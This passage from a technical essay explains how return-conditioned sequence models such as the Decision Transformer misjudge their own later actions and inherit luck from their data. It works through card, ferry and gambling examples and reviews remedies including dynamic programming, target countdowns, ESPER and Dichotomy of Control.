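The same forecasts are correct for the random players. Starting from a forecast of 1/4, half of them play a second diamond, which raises the forecast to 1/2, and the other half play a heart, which lowers it to 0, so the average stays at 1/4. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and the forecasts of someone who updates correctly by Bayes' rule must form one. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that political opinions often violate the property, because people can predict which way their own views will drift. The card player's forecast also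 violates it when the agent replaces the random players, because the agent never plays the losing heart.

The size of the drift follows from the conditioning formula. When the conditioned agent acts, the average of the next forecast is

V0(h) · (1 + I(h)),

where I is Russo's action-influence. In the card game I is 1/9 at the start and 1 in each later round after diamonds. So the forecast rises on average from 3/8 to 5/12 with the first card, and after a diamond it doubles twice. Adding up these rises, each weighted by how often the agent gets to that point, gives 1/24 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 7/24, which is the whole difference between the data's success rate of 3/8 and the agent's 2/3. Every conditioned agent that does better than its data therefore has a forecast that drifts upwards, including agents that never fail.

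An observer could detect the drift without knowing the rules of the game. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that, on average, a Bayesian's beliefs move exactly as much as her uncertainty falls. They measure movement by the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). Uncertainty falls from 3/16 after a first diamond to 0 by the end of the game. The random players' forecasts move by 3/16 on average, as the theorem requires, but the agent's forecast moves by (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. A single game with too much movement proves little, so the observer would need to average over many games.

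A trader could profit when the agent underrates its own later choices. Suppose the agent buys and sells tickets that pay 1 if it wins, at prices equal to the model's forecast. The forecast must be made without the goal in the prompt, since otherwise it is conditioned on success. After the first diamond, the trader buys a ticket for 1/4. He can sell it back for 1/2 after the second diamond, or keep it and collect 1. With the naive planner, he would instead sell tickets that pay if she completes her task, because she would pay too much for them. The trader makes money in both cases, but the naive planner changes what she wants, while the agent wants to win throughout and only underestimates its chances.

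### When the error lowers the success rate

An agent can make a badly wrong forecast and lose nothing by it. This happens in the version of the card game where a second heart decides the outcome, because that version involves no chance. An agent that uses the exact conditional probabilities can lose something only if the game involves chance, as the original does when a first heart leads to a coin toss.

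Even when outcomes depend on chance, the error does harm only if the model underrates the better action by a larger factor than the worse one. Otherwise it can help. Suppose three diamonds won only 40 percent of the time, so that opening with a heart, which wins 50 percent of the time, was the better choice. The model would rate a first diamond at 0.1, although the agent's own later play would give it a 0.4 chance of winning. The agent would then open with a heart five times in six and win 48 percent of its games. With a correct forecast, it would open with a heart only five times in nine and win 46 percent. This happens because the agent chooses actions in proportion to their ratings and habits instead of always taking the best one, so raising the worse action's rating to its correct value makes the agent choose it more often.

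Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes leave the error in place on purpose. An agent that underrates its own later choices tends to avoid long plans that need every step to go right, which could keep a capable model from carrying out dangerous ones. This protection would not work in problems that involve no chance, where the exact agent succeeds anyway, and Douglas and colleagues say that further training on the agent's behaviour removes it.

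### Too few records to learn from

Even in a deterministic environment, the error can seriously hurt performance if data are limited. The exact conditional probabilities depend on successful records, which are rare when the average player handles a promising situation badly.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a two-branch problem in which the behaviour policy takes the rewarding action on the better branch only a tenth of the time. Where both branches can supply the requested return, each additional point in the request reduces the odds of choosing the better branch by a factor of 2.5. The worse branch can return at most H/2, where H is the number of steps, so only a request above that limit rules it out. But returns that high are so rare that a developer needs about 10^(H/2) records to find even one, or 10²⁰ for a forty-step problem.

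Yet the problem itself is easy, with four states, two actions in each, and a fixed result for every action. Conventional reinforcement learning often uses dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value from the best action there and passes that value back to earlier states. This requires one example of each action. The rarest useful event, entering the better branch and taking the rewarding action, happens in at least one record in twenty, so sixty records contain it with a probability of about 95 percent. Dynamic programming can then infer that repeating the action would give a reward of 1 every time, whereas a conditioned model needs a record of a player who actually repeated it.

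The researchers saw the same failure with neural networks. They simulated a point moving on a plane, with a goal region in the centre, and recorded random walks that tended towards the top right. In one version, the point earned 1 for each moment in the goal region and lost 1 for each moment in a ring around it. Because the ring is larger than the goal, a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring, so hardly any recorded walks had positive returns. The Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler conditioned network, never achieved positive returns. They learned about the approach to the goal from random walks that wandered through the ring, whereas a competent agent would cross it quickly and stay in the goal. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, both did well, because even poor walks then contained useful information. Implicit Q-Learning, a method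 that uses dynamic programming, still did better.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

Sometimes no amount of data of the same kind is enough. Suppose that every driver from the town who takes the coast road turns left at the fork and misses the ferry. Drivers from a village join the same road just before the fork, turn right and catch the ferry. Together, the records cover a complete route from the town to the ferry, but no single driver has driven all of it. In the records, nobody who left the town by the coast road caught the ferry, so the program never takes that road from the town. More records from the same two groups would show the same pattern.

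Researchers call the missing ability trajectory stitching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes its absence as the Decision Transformer's central limitation. Dynamic programming can stitch. It learns from the villagers that the fork is a good place to be and passes that value back to the junction in the town. The conditioned model instead rates the coast road by what the drivers who took it from the town did next. That rating is zero, which is an extreme form of the mistake from the card game.

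Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023) give an example with two records in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*. In one, a traveller takes a detour and arrives. In the other, a traveller starts on the shortest path but then enters a failure state, with a penalty of 10. The best plan is to start like the second traveller and finish like the first, but the second record has a very poor return, so a model conditioned on a good return copies the detour from the first step. To test this, they collected a hundred random journeys on a six-by-six grid and removed any that came close to the best possible score. The Decision Transformer averaged 15.9 points, while Conservative Q-Learning, which uses dynamic programming, averaged 40.0.

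They then altered the records wherever Conservative Q-Learning estimated that a traveller could have earned more from a state than the traveller actually did, replacing the recorded return-to-go with the estimate and adjusting the earlier entries to match. The second traveller's first step now had a high return, because its label reflected what a good player could do afterwards. The new labels corrected the forecast directly, using estimates from outside the conditioned model. A Decision Transformer trained on the altered records averaged 42.2.

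The model's choice also depends on how much of the past it is given. A model given only the present position would turn right at the fork if something put it there, because the successful villagers turned right. A Decision Transformer is also given the start of the journey, and no successful record begins in the town and passes the fork. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with two datasets. In the easier one, all records from the starting area led to a place where other records showed the way to the goal. RvS, which is given only the present state, did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The harder dataset added records that left the starting area in another direction, and RvS failed too. It had apparently succeeded on the easier dataset only because copying the most common behavior happened to lead it to the right place.

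*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) explains why more data doesn't solve the problem. Training teaches the model about pairs of a state and a goal that occur in the same trajectory. When the data come from several demonstrators, some pairs can be missing even though each half is common, such as the town and the ferry by way of the coast road. Ordinary statistical learning is only expected to work well on examples like those in the training data, and these pairs are different. In the paper's experiments, both the Decision Transformer and RvS failed on such pairs even with abundant data. The researchers also found that widely used benchmark datasets meant to test stitching already contained many of these pairs, so some earlier successes may be weaker evidence of stitching than they seemed.

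They create the missing examples by finding a second trajectory that passed close to a state in the first, then using a later state from the second as the goal for the first one's actions. In the ferry case, this would label the town drivers' choice of the coast road as a step towards the ferry, because the villagers reached the ferry from the same stretch of road. Across ten environments, the change improved performance on unseen pairs by up to a factor of 2.5. The method requires a way to tell when two states are close, which is simple on a map but harder for images.

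For models that condition on returns, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the limit to the usual rule of subtracting each reward from the target. The rule ties the agent to the total of some recorded trajectory, so in a deterministic problem it can't earn more than the best recorded trajectory did. If the agent instead targets, at every state, the highest return that any record achieved from there, it can switch to a better record midway. But in the example with two travellers, the agent still takes the detour, because the traveller who took it has the highest recorded return from the start. The paper proves that the agent can reach the best policy the data support if it looks several steps ahead when it sets its target, which amounts to considering continuations that the original traveller didn't take.

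Larger networks may achieve some stitching without any of these devices. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to carry boxes around a grid. Some used Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an action's value from what followed it in the record, as a conditioned model does. Others used temporal-difference methods, which use the current estimate for the next state and so pass values backwards, as dynamic programming does. In one test, agents that had practised moving two of three boxes, with the third already in place, had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo agents did this nearly as well as the practice task, and enlarging the network helped more than changing the method.

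A second test was closer to the ferry example. The agents trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the temporal-difference agent succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo agents did much worse than in training. With four boxes, even the temporal-difference agent never succeeded. These agents also had an advantage over a Decision Transformer trained on fixed records, because they kept collecting new data as they learned and so increasingly estimated the value of an action from their own behaviour.

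## Targets that change along the way

An agent's goal changes if the condition given to the model at a later step is a different event from the earlier one. This can easily happen with returns. If an operator asks for 10 points at the start and still asks for 10 more after the agent has collected 3, the total requested has risen to 13. The ferry program and the card player, in contrast, misjudge their own later choices but keep the same goals throughout.

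A simple rule prevents this. Let f(s) be the target at state s, and let r be the reward the agent receives on the way to the next state, s′. The rule is

f(s) = f(s′) + r,

so the target falls by the reward just received. Once the agent has collected 3 points, the records with a return of 10 from the first step are exactly those with a return of 7 from the present one. The new target therefore picks out the same records as the old one. The Decision Transformer's subtraction follows this rule, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues make it one of the three assumptions behind their bound on the harm from chance.

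With discounted returns, a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The rule becomes f(s) = r + γ · f(s′), so the new target is (f(s) − r)/γ. If γ is 0.9, the target is 10 and the agent receives 1, the new target is 9/0.9 = 10. An operator who only subtracted the reward would set the new target to 9, which amounts to a return of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 from the earlier step instead of 10. *Read to Play (R2-Play)* (2024), for example, defines the return-to-go as a discounted sum, so the target update for a model trained on such labels must include the division by γ.

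### A target left at four points

Suppose a game has two rounds. In each round, the player either takes a safe 2 points or takes a gamble that gives 4 points one time in four and otherwise nothing. The players in the recorded games chose at random, and the operator asks the agent for at least 4 points in total.

If the agent plays safe in the first round, its counted-down target becomes at least 2 points. A safe choice always meets that target and a gamble meets it one time in four, so the conditioning formula gives the safe choice a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The agent then reaches 4 points in total with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85.

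If the operator leaves the target at 4, the model predicts the move of a player who scored at least 4 in the second round alone. Only players who gambled ever scored that much, so the agent always gambles and reaches the original total with probability 0.25.

| Who plays | Plays safe again after a safe first round | Reaches 4 points after a safe first round | Reaches 4 points overall |
|---|---|---|---|
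| Recorded players | 50% | 62.5% | 48% |
| Agent, target counted down | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Agent, target left at 4 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

The agent with the fixed number does worse than the random players it learned from, and it also fits the definition of time inconsistency. Among recorded players who opened safely and reached 4 points, four in five played safe again. The agent would continue as they did under the first condition, but it gambles under the second, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

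Predicting its own play better would help this agent only a little. If it accounted for its second-round gamble when making its first choice, it would open safely 36 percent of the time instead of 65, and its success rate would rise from 32 to 37 percent. Subtracting earned rewards from the target raises the success rate to 70 percent.

The difference is larger if the target means exactly 4 points, as it does in the Decision Transformer's training. After a safe first round, an agent that subtracts the points it has earned from its target always finishes with 4. An agent that still aims for 4 more points gambles and misses the target, because it finishes with either 6 or 2.

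### A deadline that moves

A deadline in the command also needs to be counted down as the days pass. Suppose that people in the data did a task on one of ten days, with each day equally common. The model receives only a command of the form "done within h days" and the fact that the task is still undone. In the records that fit the command, the task is equally likely to be done on any of the h days, so the agent does it today with probability 1/h.

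If the operator counts down from ten, the agent does the task on the first day with probability 1/10. If the task is not done by the second day, the probability rises to 1/9, and by the tenth day it is 1, so the task always gets done. But if the operator gives the command "done within ten days" again every morning, the probability stays at 1/10. The probability that the task is still not done is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, after ten days and about 0.12 after twenty.

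In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) formally model goal-conditioned agents that follow a command consisting of a goal and a horizon. The goal stays fixed while the horizon falls by 1 at each step, and the agent earns a reward only if it has reached the goal when the horizon gets to 0.

A model whose input includes the date does not make this mistake. On the second morning, in every record where the task is still undone, it gets done within the next nine days. The command "within ten days" excludes none of these records, so the agent acts with the correct probability, 1/9. Without the date, the model makes the mistake because the moving deadline is its only information about how much time has passed.

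The result looks like procrastination. Every morning the agent pursues a goal that it can still meet by starting tomorrow, so it puts the task off even though it has no aversion to effort. In the day-0 and day-1 example, by contrast, the planner delays because it gives more weight to immediate effort.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that an agent that always takes the best action can do even worse. In its example, the agent can cash in or wait, and the payoff for cashing in rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The agent counts only rewards from the present step and the next one. At every step, cashing in next time looks better than cashing in now, so it waits forever and gets nothing. The agent with the daily command does better because it samples its actions, which gives it a one-in-ten chance of acting each day.

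### Which weights keep the aim fixed

Lattimore and Hutter call the scheme in this example constant-horizon discounting. They contrast it with a fixed lifetime, in which the agent counts every reward up to a set date and none after. The fixed lifetime is time-consistent and corresponds to counting down to the deadline.

Their main theorem covers all schemes for weighting rewards by date. Let d_k(t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. The scheme is time-consistent in every environment if and only if there is a multiplier m_k for each k such that

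d_k(t) = m_k · d_1(t) for every t from k onwards.

A later self can give less weight to the whole future and still agree with an earlier self, as long as it keeps the relative weights of the remaining dates. If it changes the relative weights of two dates, the two selves will choose differently between some pair of rewards, one on each date.

Strotz's result about constant discounting is the special case in which a weight depends only on how far away the date is. With γ at 0.9, the agent in the cashing-in example waits two steps and takes 3/4, and it would make the same plan at each step. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistency by adding up the differences between successive selves' weights, so small departures, such as rounding errors in a constant rate, do limited harm.

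Developers of a conditioned agent apply the discount weights when they label the records with returns. If the discount rate is constant, the return at one step and the reward just received determine the return at the next step, so the target can be updated after each reward. This can fail with hyperbolic weights, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for rewards today, tomorrow and the day after. For example, an agent may have to choose between a reward of 2 on day 1 and a reward of 3.5 on day 2. On day 0, these are worth 1 and about 1.17, so a request for a return of at least 1.1 selects the later reward. On day 1, they are worth 2 and 1.75, so any minimum low enough to admit the later reward also admits the earlier one, and no new minimum can reproduce the original condition.

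Exact targets fail as well. A reward of 2 on day 1 and a reward of 3 on day 2 are both worth 1 when valued from day 0, but from day 1 they are worth 2 and 1.5. Both rewards meet the original target of 1, but a new exact target set on day 1 can match only one of them.

Sliding-window labels have a problem similar to that of the constant horizon. *Think Before You Act* (2023) defines the return-to-go as the sum of the rewards over the next K steps. If the task lasts longer than K steps, the target at each step includes a later reward that the previous target did not cover.

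Developers can still use unusual weights if they fix them at the start. They would label each record with its return as weighted from the first step, then subtract each reward from the target at its original weight. The model would also need to know the date. According to Lattimore and Hutter, every time-consistent scheme can be built by fixing the weights used at the first step, apart from rescaling.

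### The reward so far as part of the state

The countdown reflects how much reward the agent has already collected, and the agent can't consistently pursue a goal about the whole return without that information. In the two-round game, a player who needs 4 points in total should play safe in the second round if it already has 2, but gamble if it has none. A policy that sees only that it is in the second round has to act the same way in both cases.

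Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add the missing quantity to the state and call it the stock. It starts at minus the target and changes by the rule c′ = (c + r)/γ, which is the discounted countdown with the sign reversed. In the two-round game, which has no discounting, the stock starts at −4 and rises to −2 after a safe first round. At every point, the aim is to finish at 0 or above. In general,

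c_t + G_t = (c_0 + G_0)/γᵗ,

where G_t is the discounted return from time t on. The quantity that the later self tries to control is therefore the earlier self's quantity multiplied by a positive number.

Dynamic programming can then find the best policy for goals such as exceeding a threshold or finishing as close as possible to a target. To do this it keeps track of the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that for tasks of limited length this works if the goal meets two conditions, and that neither can be dropped:

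- Multiplying all outcomes by γ must not change which are preferred. "Finish above 0" meets this condition. "Finish above 1" fails it when γ is below 1, because an outcome just above 1 can shrink to below it. Without discounting, every goal passes.
- If one plan is at least as good as another from every possible situation, it must still be at least as good when chance decides the situation.

The goal of making a fixed event as likely as possible always meets the second condition, because the event's overall probability is the average of its probabilities in the separate situations. So an agent that conditions on the same event throughout has no conflict of aims, even if it forecasts its own behaviour badly.

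Other goals fail the second condition, and adding the reward so far does not fix this. Suppose an agent wants its return to be 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A coin toss sends it into one of two rooms, and in either room it can choose 0 or 1. A perfect plan chooses 0 in one room and 1 in the other. But once the agent is in a room, a certain 0 and a certain 1 are equally far from a fifty-fifty distribution, so it has no reason to follow the plan. A criterion that penalises variance, one of Lesmana and Pun's examples, has the same problem because the overall variance is not the average of the variances in each situation.

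Consistent goals can replace some of these. An investor's goal might be to maximise the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, and this goal also fails the second condition. Ávila Pires and colleagues, following earlier work, choose a suitable threshold at the start and then minimise the average shortfall below it. The investor's later selves keep that threshold instead of working out a new worst tenth.

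An agent can pursue a few goals without keeping track of past rewards. One is the plain average return, where past rewards add the same amount to every option. Another weights each recorded episode by an exponential function of its return. If each extra point doubles an episode's weight, then 2 points already collected multiply the weight of every possible continuation by 4, which leaves their relative weights unchanged.

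This helps to explain why the method in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) does not need a countdown. At every step it draws a new target from the model's predicted distribution of returns, weighted exponentially towards high returns, and then predicts an action for that target. Despite the new targets, the aim stays the same if the model's probabilities are exact and returns are undiscounted, because the actions then have the same probabilities as if the method had weighted whole records by their total return from the start.

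### What the experiments show about handling the target

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested whether a single trained agent could produce different returns on request. They put it in a four-by-four grid where one corner gave a reward of 2 and another a reward of −1, with a discount factor γ of 0.997. When asked for returns of 7, 3, −4 and −8, the agent averaged 6.95, 3.00, −3.96 and −7.87 across thirty training runs. In a second grid, the only reward was 2 and γ was ½. When asked for a discounted return of 0.25, the agent waited while its remaining target doubled at each step, from 0.25 to 0.5, 1 and 2, and then collected the reward. This agent learned by dynamic programming, so the experiment shows that the remaining target contains enough information to produce the requested return, but not how well a sequence model would use it.

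Evidence is mixed on whether sequence models achieve the returns they are asked for. Chen and colleagues varied the Decision Transformer's target over a wide range and found that the returns it achieved were highly correlated with those requested. The two matched almost perfectly on Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), however, observes that the Decision Transformer fails to align its actual return with its target, and proposes a model to reduce the gap. Correctly subtracting each reward from the target as it is received keeps the total requested return the same, but the network may still not achieve it.

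The standard Decision Transformer reads the latest target and the recent ones before it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the older targets are redundant. Each target differs from the next by the reward received in between, so the older targets add only the past rewards. In the standard model of a partly observed environment, past rewards add nothing to what the observations and actions reveal about the present state. The agent still needs to account for the reward so far, but a counted-down target already has that reward subtracted.

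The Decoupled Decision Transformer leaves the targets out of the sequence and uses only the latest one to adjust the network's output just before it predicts an action. On nine datasets from three simulated robots, the average score rose from 75.0 to 82.6, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Nearly half of the total gain came from one dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

The researchers also tried just hiding the older targets from the original network. This raised the average by only about 0.4 points, so the older targets seem to have done little harm. Most of the improvement apparently came from the new way of feeding in the latest target. On the puzzle game 2048, all three versions scored 0.93. The only reward in that game comes when the player makes a 128 tile, so the target stays the same until then.

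Wang, Liu and colleagues, from the same group, qualified the result in May 2026. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* reports that the earlier way of adjusting the network works poorly on tasks with a simulated robotic hand, where a tiny change in position can make the reward jump. Past rewards can then reveal events that the observations barely show. Designs that let the network draw on the whole series of targets did better. The best single design averaged 48.3, compared with 32.2 for the Decision Transformer. The paper's headline figure of 53.1 comes from choosing the best design separately for each task.

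These scores are weak evidence about whether an agent carries out a plan. The May paper notes that operators generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return. No record has such a return, so the target works more as a signal to do well than as a total to reach.

Other methods replace the countdown with a prediction. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two of them, Autotuned Decision Transformer and Reinformer, which use a learned estimate as the target at each step. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) uses a prediction in a system that decides when to send users notifications, where subtracting each reward is infeasible. The operator chooses a percentile, and at each step the model estimates the return-to-go at that percentile given the history.

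Re-estimating the target as a percentile can keep it realistic after bad luck, but it can also change the aim. In the two-round game, the 90th percentile of the recorded totals is 6 points. Suppose the operator asks for at least 6, and the agent gambles in the first round and wins 4. Subtracting those points leaves a target of 2, which the agent would reach with probability 0.85. Re-estimating the target as the 90th percentile of second-round scores sets it at 4 instead, so the agent gambles again and reaches 6 points in total with probability 0.25.

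Language models also seem to do better when they are told how much time is left. Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had language models negotiate under a time limit. Some were told only the total time at the start, while others were also told the remaining time at every turn. The updates often substantially increased the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. When the limit was a number of turns instead of clock time, the models almost always reached a deal. These models were not conditioned on recorded outcomes, so the experiment doesn't test the countdown rule itself, but it does show that stating a deadline once may not be enough when the model can't tell how much time has passed. Timestamps may not be enough either, since *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents keep failing even when they have them.

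## Planning on good luck

A model that predicts the actions of people who succeeded learns actions that worked partly because of luck. Russo writes that imitating successful actions "cannot re-create the luck". Every inland driver who caught the ferry found the drawbridge down, but a program that copies those drivers will find it up half the time.

The distortion follows from Bayes' rule, like the change in the agent's actions. Suppose that after action a at history h, chance leads to the next history h′ with probability P(h′|h, a). Among records that end in success, the probability is instead

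P(h′|h, a, success) = P(h′|h, a) · V0(h′) / Q0(h, a).

For the lowered bridge this gives 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. Conditioning on success makes each chance event more common to the extent that it helped. It therefore changes both the actions and the luck in the record, but the agent can reproduce only the change in actions. When actions have fixed results, V0(h′) equals Q0(h, a) and the change in luck disappears.

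### A false belief that stays the same

Suppose there is also a tunnel next to the bridge, and five of the fifty inland drivers who found the bridge up took the tunnel and caught the ferry. Now 55 inland drivers succeed, and five of them, or 9 percent, found the bridge up. A model asked to predict a successful inland trip would therefore put the chance of a raised bridge at 9 percent, although the true chance is 50 percent.

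When the program meets a raised bridge, it takes the tunnel, because every successful driver in that position did. The model would have predicted the same action for that case before the program left town. The program therefore keeps the same goal throughout and follows its plan for each situation. It misjudges how often each situation occurs, and it makes the same kind of mistake before every chance event. This is a consistent error about the world, so it doesn't fit the definition of time inconsistency. Unlike the naive planner, who mispredicts her own behaviour, the program would mispredict only the bridge, so a commitment device would have no departure from the plan to prevent.

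The false belief also does less damage than one might expect, because the conditioning formula doesn't use it to rate actions. Without the tunnel, Q0 for the inland road is 0.5, which already accounts for the real probability that the bridge is raised. Luck does more harm when it lets inferior actions succeed, because the agent then copies them, and when it makes a wild gamble more likely than good play to reach the requested outcome.

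Bad luck can also leave the agent with a target that nobody in the data reached. In the two-round game with a safe 2 points or a one-in-four chance of 4, suppose the operator asks for at least 6 points in total. The agent gambles in the first round five times in nine, and three-quarters of those gambles score nothing, so in about 42 percent of games it enters the last round needing 6 points when only 4 are available. V0 is zero there, so the conditioning formula is undefined. A neural network will still produce some action, but Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that training places no constraint on behaviour so far outside the data. An operator who wanted points would prefer a safe 2 to nothing, but the request for 6 gives the agent no reason to take them.

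### The gambling game

Paster and colleagues built a game with one move and three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives 1 half the time, but its losses the other half bring its average down to −2.5. The third averages −5 and never gives exactly 1. The recorded players chose at random.

When asked for a reward of 1, the agent copies the players who received 1. Two-thirds of them took the sure payment and one-third won the gamble. The agent therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17, although always taking the sure payment would earn it 1 every time. More data would not change these proportions.

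Conditioning on a high return does more harm when that return is rare. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that always gives a reward of 10 with one that gives 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. If the operator asks for 100, the highest return in the data, the agent always takes the gamble and averages 1. Recorded players who chose each action half the time would have averaged 5.5, so conditioning makes the agent perform much worse than its data. The operator could avoid this by asking for 10, but would have to know that 10 is the best return the agent can reliably get.

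### How much chance the method tolerates

The bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved says how far the agent's average return can fall below the requested return:

shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

As before, ε is the chance of an unexpected result at each step, α is the share of records that achieve the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point.

One part of the bound, εH², covers bad luck while the agent acts. A run of H steps contains an unexpected result with probability at most εH, and that can lower the score by at most H points. The rest, ε(1/α + 1)H², covers the chance that the agent copies actions that reached the target only through an unexpected result. Conditioning divides by the share of records that reached the target, which can magnify the probability of an unexpected result by up to 1/α. If one record in a hundred contains an unexpected result,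 such results can explain at most 2% of the successes when half of all records reach the target, but up to half when only two in a hundred do.

Changing the target sometimes solves the problem. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. An agent asked for 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. Lowering the target to 0.99 makes it always choose the safe action.

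In another example, which repeats the earlier problem of a rare good action and a common bad one with more extreme numbers, no target return makes the agent play well. The good action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad action pays 1 with probability 0.01, but the recorded players take the good action only 1 percent of the time. As before, an agent asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time, so it averages 0.5, while the best policy would average 0.99. The only other return in the data is 0, and an agent asked for that takes the good action about once in ten thousand games.

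The bound is nearly tight in this example. The requested return occurs in 1.98 percent of records, so the bound allows a shortfall of 0.525, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. The method can still fail in an environment that behaves as expected 99 percent of the time if the good behaviour is rare enough in the records.

### Taking the luck out of the condition

If luck in the condition causes the trouble, the developer can condition on something that contains no luck. This is the practical use of Paster and colleagues' theorem, under which an agent reliably reaches a goal if success carries no information about chance events. Their method, ESPER, replaces each record's return with the average return of similar records, in three stages:

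- A network sorts the trajectories into groups. Training rewards it when the group helps a second network to predict the actions, and penalises it when the group helps a third network to predict what the environment does next.
- Another network estimates the average return of each group.
- The developer trains a conditioned policy as usual, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, the ideal groups correspond to the three actions. Lucky and unlucky gamblers then share the label −2.5, and only records of players who took the sure payment are labelled 1, so an agent asked for 1 always takes it.

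Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this game and on two harder ones. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 percent chance of failing to place pieces in the rightmost column. Some of the data came from a player who always used that column, which works only against an opponent that leaves it open. In the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random. The best possible average in each game is 1, and the table gives each method's best result after tuning.

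| Game | Conditioning on the return | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of the gap in the harder games is uncertain. The paper's text gives the return-conditioned agent's best Connect Four average as 0.2, not 0.8. In 2048, Wang, Liu and colleagues later reported 0.93 for a Decision Transformer with the same reward, so differences in the data or the implementation may matter a good deal. Paster and colleagues' own results still fit the theory. Giving the return-conditioned agent twenty times as much 2048 data did not improve it, and in the gambling game, ESPER agents did worse when the prediction network could guess chance events from their groups.

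ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER accounts for luck in the next state but can miss luck in the reward. They add that it gives the same label to groups that have the same average return but behave very differently, so one policy has to cover both.

### Dichotomy of Control

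Yang and colleagues' own method gives every record a learned label z that summarises its future. The label may reveal what the agent will do, but must reveal nothing about the next reward or state that the history and the current action don't already tell. In symbols, for the reward r and next state s′ after any history h and action a,

MI(r; z | h, a) = 0 and MI(s′; z | h, a) = 0,

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. Simply limiting the total information in z would not work. A tight limit removes information about actions along with the luck, while a loose one lets the luck back in.

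At the start of a task, the program samples many labels, estimates the average return of the records with each label, and uses the label with the highest estimate throughout. In the jackpot example, a label can depend on which action was taken but not on whether the gamble won. The average return is 1 for the gamble's label and 10 for the safe action's, so the program chooses the safe action.

Yang and colleagues proved that, if the constraints hold exactly and the networks learn perfectly, the agent's average return equals the model's prediction for its label. They call this agreement between forecast and result "consistency." It holds because records with a given label contain chance events at their real odds, so an agent that copies the actions in those records reproduces them with the same frequencies.

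This guarantee covers the agent's own later choices as well as its luck. In the ferry case, a label could stand for "coast road, then right". All ten drivers with that label caught the ferry, while the inland label averages 0.5. The program would choose the coast road, turn right and always catch the ferry. Because it picks the best label instead of copying successful drivers' choices in proportion to their frequency, it also avoids inheriting their habits. However, the data must include someone who drove the whole route, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still can't join parts of different trajectories well.

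The experiments began with the two-action problem, where changing the target does not help, using a thousand records and several levels of chance. Return conditioning did not favour either action, as expected from the formula, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result at every level. The next test was FrozenLake, a grid where the agent often slips sideways. When random actions made up 30 percent of the data, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 70 percent, it had little advantage over plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably. On simulated robots with added noise, Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, by a wider margin on harder robots such as Humanoid.

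Later work extends this approach to opponents. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels recorded trajectories before training a Decision Transformer, so that random transitions affect its value estimates less.

### Holding the odds fixed

Researchers in control theory met the same problem in control as inference, where they treat a decision problem as a question about probabilities and solve it with standard inference methods. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches a yes-or-no variable to each step, which is "yes" with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. (Subtracting a large enough constant from all rewards keeps these probabilities at or below 1.) The planner then assumes that every variable is "yes" and infers the actions. Under this assumption, each trajectory's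 probability is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward.

If actions have fixed results, this favours high-reward trajectories as intended. With chance, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp V(s′)],

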